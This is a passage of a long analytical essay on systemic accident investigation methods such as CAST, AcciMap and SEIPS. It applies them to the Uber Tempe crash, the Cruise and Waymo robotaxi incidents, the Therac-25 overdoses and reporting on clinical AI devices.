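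Three of the four controllers relied on the operator, and she seems to have relied on the car. Yet none of the three had live information about whether she was watching the road. Unlatching her seat belt ended automated driving, but the software did not check where she was looking. The camera pointed at her belonged to a separate fleet-monitoring system, whose recordings supervisors could watch afterwards. The control structure connects weak braking, a lone operator and light regulation, which a list of contributing factors would show as separate problems. All three depended on the unchecked assumption that she was watching the road.

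### What "did not brake" leaves open

The operator's unsafe action raises further questions, and the NTSB's evidence answers some of them.

The design of the car's alerts encouraged the operator to expect a warning whenever she needed to take over, though no record shows that she did expect one. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had sounded an alert because automated driving was about to disengage, and she took the wheel three seconds later. The car also gave early warning when it was about to leave its mapped route. But when it calculated that it was about to hit someone, it gave no alert for one second.

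An alert at the start of that second would still have come only 1.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's disabled system included a collision warning as well as automatic braking, and in Volvo's simulation the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. At the braking rate police measured on that road, the operator would then have had little more than a second to react in order to stop short of Herzberg. She had taken three seconds to respond to the earlier alert, though it was not urgent. A warning would probably have helped less than automatic braking, which did not depend on her.

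Her uneventful laps may have included encounters with jaywalkers. Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and she and other operators told investigators that they had met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks while the software was driving. If the car had coped with those people, she would have had some reason to trust it with the next one, but investigators would need records of those encounters to know whether it had. The NTSB did establish that Uber trained its operators on a closed course to look out for jaywalkers, but did not design its software to expect them, so the company's knowledge of jaywalking did not shape the software's path predictions.

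If the design of the job contributed to her lapse, it more likely did so by giving her too little to do than by distracting her with other tasks or tiring her. The NTSB found that removing the second person had added to her workload, but she did not touch the tablet during the last 19 minutes, and it displayed nothing that required her to. She had been driving for only about 45 minutes when the crash happened, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

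Uber supervised its operators through occasional video checks and by encouraging them to report colleagues who broke the rules. When the company reduced the crew of each car to one person, it removed a second observer and also weakened this channel of feedback, because the colleague best placed to see someone using a phone was no longer there. Tempe had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, and Uber could not document how often they checked the video, because it kept records only when they found an infraction. Its managers therefore could not have calculated how common phone use was. The operator had received a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required anyone to measure whether she watched the road.

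These answers lead to different remedies from a finding of distraction alone. The camera system that Uber installed after the crash chimed at an inattentive operator and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video, so it supplied two of the missing lines of feedback. Uber also let any employee ask for testing to be suspended over a safety concern. If Arizona had adopted the NTSB's recommendation to require applications with a plan for managing operators' inattention, the state would also have received information. None of these measures guarantees attention, since people can ignore chimes and reports, but an organisation that receives the reports can at least find out that its safeguard isn't working.

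CAST's questions are also useful for examining the pedestrian's actions. Stanton wrote that Herzberg did not obey the crossing sign because it was small and unlit and the brick path across the median was inviting. "Did not obey" implies that the sign's message reached her, but according to the NTSB, the two signs on her side of the median faced the roadway, so someone already standing on the median would probably have seen only their backs. After the crash, the city made the signs double-sided and replaced the brick path with rocks. The NTSB could not establish how Herzberg had reached the median, so a better sign might not have stopped her.

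### The 737 MAX and the limits of testing a part

A control structure can also fail because a controller trusts evidence from a different system. Boeing added an automatic subsystem to its 737 MAX airliner that could push the aircraft's nose down. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed many of the safety activities around this addition. The company argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record on the KC-46 military tanker was sufficient evidence that it was safe. The MAX version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

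Their account is a short illustration, not a CAST analysis, but it separates two process models that the phrase "pilot error" would merge. The regulators based their model of the subsystem on another aircraft, and correcting it required evidence from the aircraft that would carry passengers. The pilots' model left out the differences, which better training could have corrected. A full CAST study would also have to support the claim about business pressure with evidence of what particular managers knew and were asked to do.

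Kroll and colleagues use such cases to argue that AI developers rely too heavily on testing components. The AUC in their title is a score for how well a model performs on a benchmark. They also count results on tests of fairness, safety or alignment as properties of a component. They say good results are necessary but do not establish that the system in which people use the model is safe. They also warn against treating a large general-purpose model as a single part, because this hides the many inputs, components and human choices behind it.

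One of their examples is a model that US health providers used to select high-risk patients for extra care. It estimated how ill patients were from the past cost of their care. Black patients spend less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been concerned about bias, but they did not see that using cost as the measure had introduced it. The flaw is the same as with the misplaced thermostat, because a model can predict cost accurately and still be wrong about illness.

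The wider argument has the same weakness as Rasmussen's idea of drift. Kroll and colleagues say that the preconditions of disaster, such as constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news", are common in the information technology sector, so finding them after a failure explains little. CAST is more precise because it requires an investigator to show which command or report the rush or the silence affected, and how that changed what a particular controller did.

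### What the method demands

CAST needs a good deal of evidence, especially about senior people. Reconstructing a controller's process model takes interviews, minutes or messages, which outsiders are less likely to have for controllers higher in the structure. Even with the NTSB's report, readers have to infer Arizona's reasoning. CAST's defenders can reply that an empty space under "process model" shows investigators whom to interview next. That is a good reply for an agency with legal powers, but a researcher working from public documents may have to leave the space empty or guess.

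Investigators could reconstruct what Uber's software represented because it sorted objects into a few named classes and logged them. If a system did not record its intermediate states in a readable form, investigators would have only its inputs and actions to work from.

The method also takes time and skill. Stanton and two other human-factors specialists rated it low for ease of use and high for time required, with a medium demand for training and a heavy reliance on subject-matter experts. These ratings are judgements, and Stanton's report gives no timings of actual analyses. Leveson, by contrast, calls the approaches built on her theory "orders of magnitude less expensive". She invented the theory, and her claim covers a whole family of engineering methods, so it does not establish the cost of a single accident investigation.

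Some of the work of a CAST analysis could be done before any accident. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes a companion technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in a system and shares CAST's theory of accidents. A company that has used STPA already has a diagram of its control structure, and after an accident its investigators can start by comparing that diagram with what happened. Uber, which had no formal safety plan, had little of this kind to give investigators. Investigators would still need to check an existing diagram for errors. One drawn at Uber in early 2018, for example, would probably have shown an attentive operator as a working safeguard.

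As with an AcciMap, analysts decide where the control structure ends. Stanton drew his AcciMap and control structure of the Tempe crash from the same evidence, but only the control structure includes NHTSA. Leveson observed that accident models impose patterns on an accident and can filter what investigators collect and call a cause. This applies to her own model too, since someone who looks for inadequate control will tend to find it. CAST does not limit the kind of loss under study. A master's thesis by Braden Brower, listed by MIT PSAS among STAMP research, applies it to the overhaul of an American aircraft carrier to study suicide and substance abuse among sailors.

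Stanton adds that the hierarchy can mislead, because relationships between organisations are not always those of superior and subordinate. Volvo supplied Uber's cars and negotiated with Uber over the brakes, but it was not Uber's regulator, so placing Volvo at the top of the diagram overstates its authority. Analysts can best guard against this by stating what power each controller had and how they know. Readers can then dispute a particular line in the diagram more easily than they could a general finding about safety culture.

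Deliberate rule-breaking is also an awkward fit for CAST. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to generally assume that people acted in good faith and made the best judgements they could with the information they had. This assumption suits a pilot who was never told about a subsystem better than an operator who streamed a television show against a rule she knew. Investigators using CAST can record that she knew the rule without excusing her, and they still ask why nobody at Uber detected what she was doing.

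A company could also carry out a STAMP analysis, file the diagram and treat the exercise as proof of safety. Kroll and colleagues describe this danger in risk management generally, where people perform required activities as an end in themselves, and they criticise AI audits and documentation that nobody has shown to reduce risk. A control structure can be misused in the same way if analysts draw it from policies and never check what people do. Uber's policies required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash. As far as the NTSB could tell, drugs played no part in the operator's lapse, but she had never taken any of these tests, and her supervisor did not ask for one at the scene.

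## Crashes of vehicles with no driver on board

Everyone who analysed the Tempe crash had to decide how much weight to give the person in the driver's seat. In a driverless taxi, that seat is empty. If investigators of driverless crashes find causes in design and management without any special procedure, the absence of a driver to blame may explain the shift in focus to those causes just as well as systemic analysis does.

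Cars with no driver on board still have some human oversight. The companies that run them employ remote assistants, who give a car information or advice from an operations centre while its software does the driving. In the cases below, the assistants became involved only after a car had sent a query or hit someone.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had permission from California to carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars was waiting, empty, at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.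 The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the Cruise robotaxi started moving again to pull over, with the woman underneath. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped when the software detected a slipping wheel. Without that detection, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Cruise later paid her more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in Koopman (2024), *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*.

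There are three main accounts of the causes. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical root causes. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with a California regulator and attached a redacted copy of Exponent's. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, then merged the timelines from both reports. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), he notes that both firms left Cruise's safety practices out of their scope.

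*GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) notes that Cruise paid for the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm had access to more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but it did not interview the regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favorably as possible.

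### Causes in the software

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. As in Tempe, the system ran as designed, and Koopman's timeline shows the design's shortcomings. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would clear the lane in time. The software then predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not check whether two other road users might hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently.

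The woman entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have prevented the collision, but the software took another half a second to send the brake command. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began a manoeuvre to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop. An error in the car's map contributed to the decision to move. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

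Exponent listed the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might re-enter the lane as a contributing factor. It also conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, using a human driver where a human would have reacted too slowly and an immature robot where a human would have understood what had happened. He also points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

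Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical". This is a fair defence of the car's behaviour in the seconds before the impact, since few designers would have planned for a neighbouring car throwing someone into the lane. It does not justify the dragging afterwards, because once the car had hit something that might be a person, the safe response was to stay still, which required no prediction.

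### Remote staff, leaders and regulators

Cruise's remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to an internal interviewer's notes, one of them had seen the pedestrian land on the bonnet and heard the bumps. None of the three accounts blames the assistants for the dragging, because the car moved without input from them. Koopman proposes making the car wait for their approval before it moves after a collision.

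Cruise first rated the crash as minor because its remote assistants had described it that way, and took two hours to upgrade the rating. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise did. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and the remote centre held data showing that the car had moved. But the crisis team learned of the dragging only at 3:45 the next morning, when an engineer retrieved that data. By then, the communications team had drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped completely straight after the impact.

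A CAST analyst would mark this as missing feedback and ask why the assistants called the crash minor. Koopman notes that the rating remains unexplained. Quinn Emanuel identified the two assistants in the notes only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December 2023. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed government officials on 3 October. Its leaders planned to rely on the full video to show the dragging, so nobody mentioned it aloud, and poor internet connections probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed the disclosure failures on poor leadership, misjudgement, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to the public. It did not find that anyone had set out to mislead. California's Department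 of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the chief executive later resigned.

Cruise's first written report to NHTSA omitted the dragging. Although the inquiry examined management, it attributed the omission to a paralegal who had drafted and filed the report with little oversight. Koopman points to messages in which the deputy general counsel and the communications director approved a draft that did not mention the dragging.

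Koopman also criticises Cruise's management because staff abandoned the crisis plan, which took too much manual work, and the company kept its other cars running after the crash. He argues that Cruise had removed the safety drivers from its cars too early, apparently for business and publicity reasons. Neither report examined that motive, so it is his inference. A driver on board could well have prevented or shortened the dragging, because the impact would have alerted even a distracted person 1.8 seconds before the car moved off. His suggestion that a driver might also have stopped before the first impact is weaker, because it assumes the driver would have been alert, and the Tempe operator was not.

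### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs the largest test of cars overseen only by remote assistants. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) estimated that its driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to police, per mile, than human drivers in the same areas. But the cars repeatedly and illegally passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The Austin school district had documented 23 such incidents by January 2026, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

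In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained to NHTSA why it was recalling the software of 3,067 vehicles. It had designed the software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it released a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Together, these could cause a car waiting for a school bus to calculate that it was in the way and drive on. In November, Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took precedence over getting out of its way.

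This explanation and its remedy both concern design. The explanation does not cover why testing before the release missed the problem, and it may be incomplete in other ways. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, and the new release cannot have caused any that took place before August. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA noted that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

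In one of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles, not described as automated, also passed it, and nobody was hurt. These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

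The NTSB included the assistant's answer in the sequence of events but did not call it a cause or a contributing factor, because it had not yet determined the probable cause. Two days later, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026). The explanation stopped at the first person to appear in the record, although the assistant was in another state and had only answered a question.

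To explain the assistant's wrong answer, investigators would need to know what the video showed, how long the assistant had to reply, how many other cars needed attention and what Waymo had taught its staff to count as active signals. They would also need to ask why one wrong reply could let a correctly stopped car move. The Waymo car waited for a person before moving, as Koopman wanted Cruise's car to do, but the person's mistake overrode the software's correct decision. A stronger design might keep the car stationary whenever its own sensors detected an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant replied.

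The NTSB is also investigating a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl who was crossing the road near her school. She had minor injuries. The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026) first mentions a remote assistant after the impact, when the assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Cruise's staff had neither called the emergency services nor directed their car before it moved.

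Waymo said its car braked to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That comparison concerns braking in the same situation, so it doesn't settle whether the car should have been going more slowly beside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA's separate investigation covers that question.

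Both NTSB cases were still open when the agency last updated its list of *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* in April 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the agency expected the school bus investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

### What moved the findings

The four questions give different results for each account. The entry for Quinn Emanuel's recommendations follows a summary by Smart Cities Dive.

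| Account | System levels | Overseer's lapse | Recommendations for | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn Emanuel on Cruise | Management | Recorded, not explained | Cruise and GM | Crisis response, compliance, relations with regulators |
| Exponent on Cruise | Car and software | Outside its scope | Nobody | None |
| Koopman on Cruise | Software, remote staff, management | Partly explained | Cruise and other developers | Design changes and new procedures |
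| Waymo's recall form | Software | Remote assistants not mentioned | Waymo, which had already acted | Design change |
| NTSB on Austin, preliminary | Car, remote staff | Recorded, not yet explained | Nobody yet | None yet |

None of these investigators used AcciMap, CAST or another named systemic method, but the four finished accounts still include factors in design, management or both. It helped that there was no operator on board to name first, but that cannot be the whole reason, because the NTSB found factors at the same levels in Tempe, where an operator was on board.

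Investigators could still blame a person, even though the Cruise car had no driver. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the crash would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver, and police found that driver most at fault. Cruise's leaders spent the first night trying to get the same point into the news. They were right about who caused the first collision, but the Nissan's driver had no part in the Cruise car pulling over with a woman under it.

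The investigators' assignments better explain why their findings differed. Lawyers whom Cruise had asked about disclosure found failings in leadership, and engineers studying the car found failings in its software. Waymo described a defect because it was filling in a defect report. Nobody was assigned to find out why Cruise's managers accepted a car that would move off by itself after hitting someone. Koopman suspects they were reacting to criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking the streets, but he relied only on the published reports.

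A systemic method would have made that gap harder to overlook. CAST would have led investigators to ask what the managers believed, and an actor map would have included the state agencies that let Cruise operate without safety drivers. Koopman's account is the broadest, but even it offers no lessons for those agencies. A systemic method can widen an inquiry, though, only if whoever commissions the inquiry allows the extra questions.

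Crash statistics are little help in determining how often remote assistants contribute to crashes. In the federal data for 2021 to 2024, Teoh and colleagues found that every driverless crash coded as involving a remote operator or assistant was Cruise's, while Waymo's were all coded as having no operator. The code for remote staff also does not distinguish someone steering the car from someone responding to its requests for guidance.

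## Accidents in computer-controlled and AI-assisted medical care

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. In some of these accidents, the operator saw an error message and pressed a key to continue the treatment. An investigator looking for a human error could have blamed the operator and ended the inquiry.

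*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) is the fullest account, drawn from lawsuits, company letters and regulators' files. Leveson wrote it a decade before she published STAMP, with Clark Turner, an attorney who was then her doctoral student. No agency ever officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how the manufacturer developed and managed the software, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*.

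### Why the operators pressed "proceed"

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. The X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much electron current as the electron mode, because a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment for each mode into the beam's path. If the current was at X-ray strength and the turntable was in the wrong position, the beam could badly burn a patient.

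On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to accept the other values. The screen displayed "beam ready". When she started the treatment, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units of radiation out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P, for "proceed". The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to fetch help when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months after the accident, and later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180.

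The fault was in the software's timing. The software took about eight seconds to set a series of magnets, and it should have checked throughout for changes to the prescription. But it cleared the flag that triggered this check after the first magnet, so it could miss a later correction. One part of the program then positioned the turntable for electrons after another had set the beam for X-rays. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault. He had to practise before he could type quickly enough, and he found that the fault depended on editing the prescription quickly.

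The operator had good reasons to treat the stop as harmless. The manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and the machine classed this one as a "treatment pause", which an operator could clear with one key up to five times before a full reset. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 stops for low dose rates on some days. The Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. The intense beam had also overwhelmed the sensors, which registered too little radiation, so all the feedback available to her supported her belief that the patient had received too small a dose.

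Pressing P was standard practice elsewhere too. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator whose screen displayed "no dose" restarted the treatment four times. A hospital technician then found nothing wrong with the machine.

A more cautious operator would not have prevented the deaths in Tyler. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake while treating another patient. This time the intercom worked, and she went in as soon as she heard him moaning, but the first burst had already given him a fatal dose.

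Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue", and they are right about that first burst, which came before any message. The messages mattered more for the next patient. After the first accident, the hospital used the machine for the rest of the day. The hospital returned it to service on 7 April, after engineers failed to reproduce the malfunction and other tests ruled out an electrical fault. A message warning of a possible overdose might have kept the machine out of use until Hager found the cause.

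### Interlocks, old code and unreported accidents

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had also helped to build the earlier Therac-20, which had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented an unsafe beam. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of it reused from older machines.

The Therac-20 contained the same software fault. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that its fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. He traced this to the unusual ways beginners edited the settings. The same kind of mistake and the same faulty code killed patients in Tyler but only blew fuses in Chicago, which is unusually good evidence that the missing interlocks mattered.

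AECL had reused code from an older machine, but the code's earlier use was little evidence that it was safe, because the older machine's hardware had hidden the fault. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, without justification.

Poor reporting kept each hospital from learning about accidents at the others. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and engineers told him it could not. The patient sued in November 1985, yet in February 1986 AECL wrote to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that there had apparently been no similar injuries. According to Hager, AECL told the Tyler hospital in March that it knew of no overdoses. US rules at the time required manufacturers and importers,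 but not hospitals, to report serious injuries.

AECL blamed the Hamilton accident on a switch, although it could not reproduce a switch failure. It then claimed that its repair had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". Yakima's physicist later cited this claim as one reason staff had not suspected the machine when a patient developed a striped burn. Canadian regulators had identified the danger of the P key. In November 1985, four months before the first Tyler accident, they asked AECL to make a dose-rate malfunction stop the treatment completely. AECL only reduced the number of permitted restarts from five to three.

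The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective in May 1986 and rejected several versions of AECL's repair plan. The final plan included a hardware shutdown, an independent sensor for the turntable, understandable messages and a requirement that operators re-enter all the settings after a dose malfunction. Most of these measures changed the machine's design. An FDA official wrote that he could not be certain AECL had found every software error but was confident the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

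Leveson and Turner found contributing factors at every level, from the code to the regulators, before AcciMap or CAST existed. Their evidence is weakest on AECL's management. They could say only that the company's software engineering was "presumably" below standard, because AECL released little about it and none of the employees questioned could describe the programmer's training. Thirty years later, Leveson still found in *The Therac-25* that many hardware engineers had great confidence in software.

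### What "use error" covers in reports on clinical AI

US law has required hospitals to report serious device incidents since 1990. The FDA collects reports from hospitals, manufacturers and others in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. An early analysis of reports from 2015 to 2021 found that user errors with machine-learning devices were especially likely to cause harm. More recent work gives reasons to be careful with the category of user error.

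Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 devices. Two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. The database classifies the events as 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths, and both death reports described the device as unrelated. None of the reports recorded where the event happened, and about a third lacked a date, compared with 22 percent for medical devices generally.

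Babic and colleagues found many events recorded as malfunctions that the written descriptions attributed to users or technicians. One glucose-monitor user got a wrong reading from an expired cartridge of test strips. Another report concluded that there had been "misuse of the device". This correction is useful for counting software failures, but attributing an event to the user also works as a stop rule, one that the manufacturer often applies. An investigator could go on to ask why the monitor gave a reading from an expired cartridge and whether the app could have refused it.

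The same problem arises with a heart scan that wrongly came back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, attributed the result to an analyst's mistake rather than its software, so Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label. But the patient's doctor received a single result that depended on both the software and the analyst. If an analyst's mistake could affect that result without being noticed, the process was unsafe, regardless of where the error occurred.

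Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. They combined MAUDE reports with safety notices from 18 European countries and classified the problems using a finer scheme of 27 international codes. Two researchers coded the European notices independently and agreed well (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

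| Type of problem | Devices with such a report | Of these, recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | 31 | 12 |
| Software | 38 | 11 |
| Output | 26 | 10 |
| Interface between person and device | 7 | 4 |

Ren and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that use-related problems most often triggered recalls. The study recorded whether a recalled device had ever had a usage problem, not why the company recalled it, and a device could have several codes. Usage problems were recorded for only one more recalled device than software problems. In the study's statistical model, a usage problem roughly tripled the rate of recall, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

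The scheme's definition of a usage problem is more informative than the count. It covers cases in which people did not use the device as the manufacturer expected, and the scheme has a separate code for the interface. A coder could file the Tyler operator's keypress under usage, the unexplained message under interface and the false dose reading under output. The choice would depend on how much the report's writer knew.

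The study also points to clinical testing, a factor well above the level of the individual user. Companies had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices that had no clinical performance study, against 2.6 percent of those that had one. The difference shrank after adjustment for other characteristics, so it is only suggestive.

Individual reports can miss some AI failures. Babic and colleagues imagine software that gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is plainly wrong, since a healthy patient could belong to the other 20 percent. The error becomes apparent only when someone compares the predictions for the whole group with the outcomes. Doctors may also ignore a useless tool without reporting it. The database does not record how often people use each device, so no one can calculate rates of harm from its counts.

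### How health services investigate

Hospitals have commonly used root cause analysis, which traces an incident back to its underlying causes. Wong and Pawlicki report that these analyses often stop at human error and that investigators tend to look for a single cause. Health services have since adopted approaches that focus on working conditions.

SEIPS (Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety) is a model that Pascale Carayon and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison introduced in 2006. It describes a work system of people, their tasks, their tools and technology, the physical surroundings and the organisation. Later versions added the external environment, which includes regulation. These elements shape the process of care, which in turn shapes the outcomes for patients and staff. An investigator examines each element and how they combined. In Tyler, this would have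 led the investigator from the operator to the broken intercom, the unexplained codes and the training that had reassured her.

NHS England recommends SEIPS in its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, published in 2022. The previous framework required hospitals to investigate incidents that met a threshold of seriousness. Hospitals now decide in advance which kinds of incident they can learn most from, and choose between a full investigation and quicker methods such as a team debrief. Some events, including certain deaths, still require an investigation. NHS England excludes decisions about blame or liability from these reviews and asks hospitals to involve patients, families and staff.

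This flexibility could help with clinical AI, because a hospital may study a pattern of near misses before anyone is seriously harmed. SEIPS is less helpful for following a problem beyond the hospital, because it places suppliers and regulators in one broad external category, whereas an AcciMap or a control structure would show what each of them did. A hospital also has little power to make a supplier explain how its software works.

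### Predicting the hazards of AI-assisted diagnosis

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA, the STAMP-based technique for predicting hazards, to software that helps doctors interpret medical images. It describes what could go wrong, but does not explain any past accident or estimate how often each hazard occurs.

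The main parts of Hagiwara and colleagues' control structure are the clinician, the diagnostic software and a module that explains the software's output. The clinician runs the software, asks for clarification, verifies the result and makes the final diagnosis. They examined what would happen if each step were missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short, and identified 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. For example, the software might give a misleading diagnosis, or the module might give an unclear explanation. The clinician might accept a result without checking it, or dismiss the software's advice entirely.

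From these they drew six design rules:

1. Make explanations clear and clinically relevant.
2. Show the software's status and its confidence in a result.
3. Let clinicians ask for further explanation.
4. Encourage them to rely on the software neither too much nor too little.
5. Point out when different explanations conflict.
6. Keep the display simple enough for busy clinical work.

The rules concern design, so they are stronger than an instruction to be vigilant. Some of the features meant to implement them are weaker, because the prototype relies partly on prompts to reflect and reminders to verify. The analysis also focuses narrowly on the clinician's interaction with the interface. Hagiwara and colleagues left out data quality and algorithm failures, and their control structure does not include hospital managers, the manufacturer or the regulator. It therefore cannot show why a clinician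 might have too little time to verify anything.

They tested only one part of the design, a score for how far different explanations agree. The test used 40 images of moles and melanomas and involved no clinicians. Two techniques each highlighted the areas that had most influenced the software, and the score was the area highlighted by both divided by the total area highlighted by either. The average was 0.13, where 1 would be complete agreement. A second pair of techniques, which ranked medical concepts instead of areas, agreed better, with an average of 0.70 on a different measure.

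Hagiwara and colleagues treat a score of 0.4 or less as a warning sign. Given the average of 0.13 and the small spread they report, at least four in five images must have scored below 0.4 on the first measure. A warning at that threshold would appear for most patients, and clinicians would probably learn to dismiss it, as the Therac-25 operators dismissed daily malfunctions. In the example chosen to show the benefit, the software misclassifies a harmless mole as a melanoma with high confidence, and the doctor looks again because of a "relatively low" score of 0.363, which is nearly three times the average.

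The test also did not establish whether diagnoses are more likely to be wrong when agreement is low. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can agree when an answer is wrong and differ when it is right, and they plan studies with clinicians. For now, the list of hazards is useful mainly as a set of questions for designers and investigators.

### Investigating a missed diagnosis

Nobody appears to have published an AcciMap or CAST analysis of an accident involving clinical AI, and no national safety body appears to have published a full investigation of one. This doesn't mean such accidents are rare. MAUDE reports contain too little detail to reconstruct an event, and hospitals may not keep a record of what the software displayed or what the clinician opened. The same gap existed in Marietta, where the Therac-25's printout was switched off, leaving no paper record of the treatment.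 Patient confidentiality and suppliers' trade secrets also prevent outside researchers from seeing the evidence that does exist.

*From model failure to system harm* (2026) proposes a fuller incident report that would include the software version, the input, the output and its uncertainty, the user's response and what happened to the patient next. With such records, an investigator could study a missed diagnosis in the way CAST requires.

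In this hypothetical case, a radiologist examines a chest X-ray with software that marks suspicious areas. The software marks nothing, the radiologist reports the image as normal, and another hospital finds a tumour eight months later. The tumour is visible on the original image to anyone who knows where to look.

| Controller | What to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Did they judge the image before or after seeing the software's result? What did they take an unmarked image to mean? | Viewing log, interview |
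| Software | What did this version calculate, and how close was the tumour to the threshold for a mark? | Stored output, version history |
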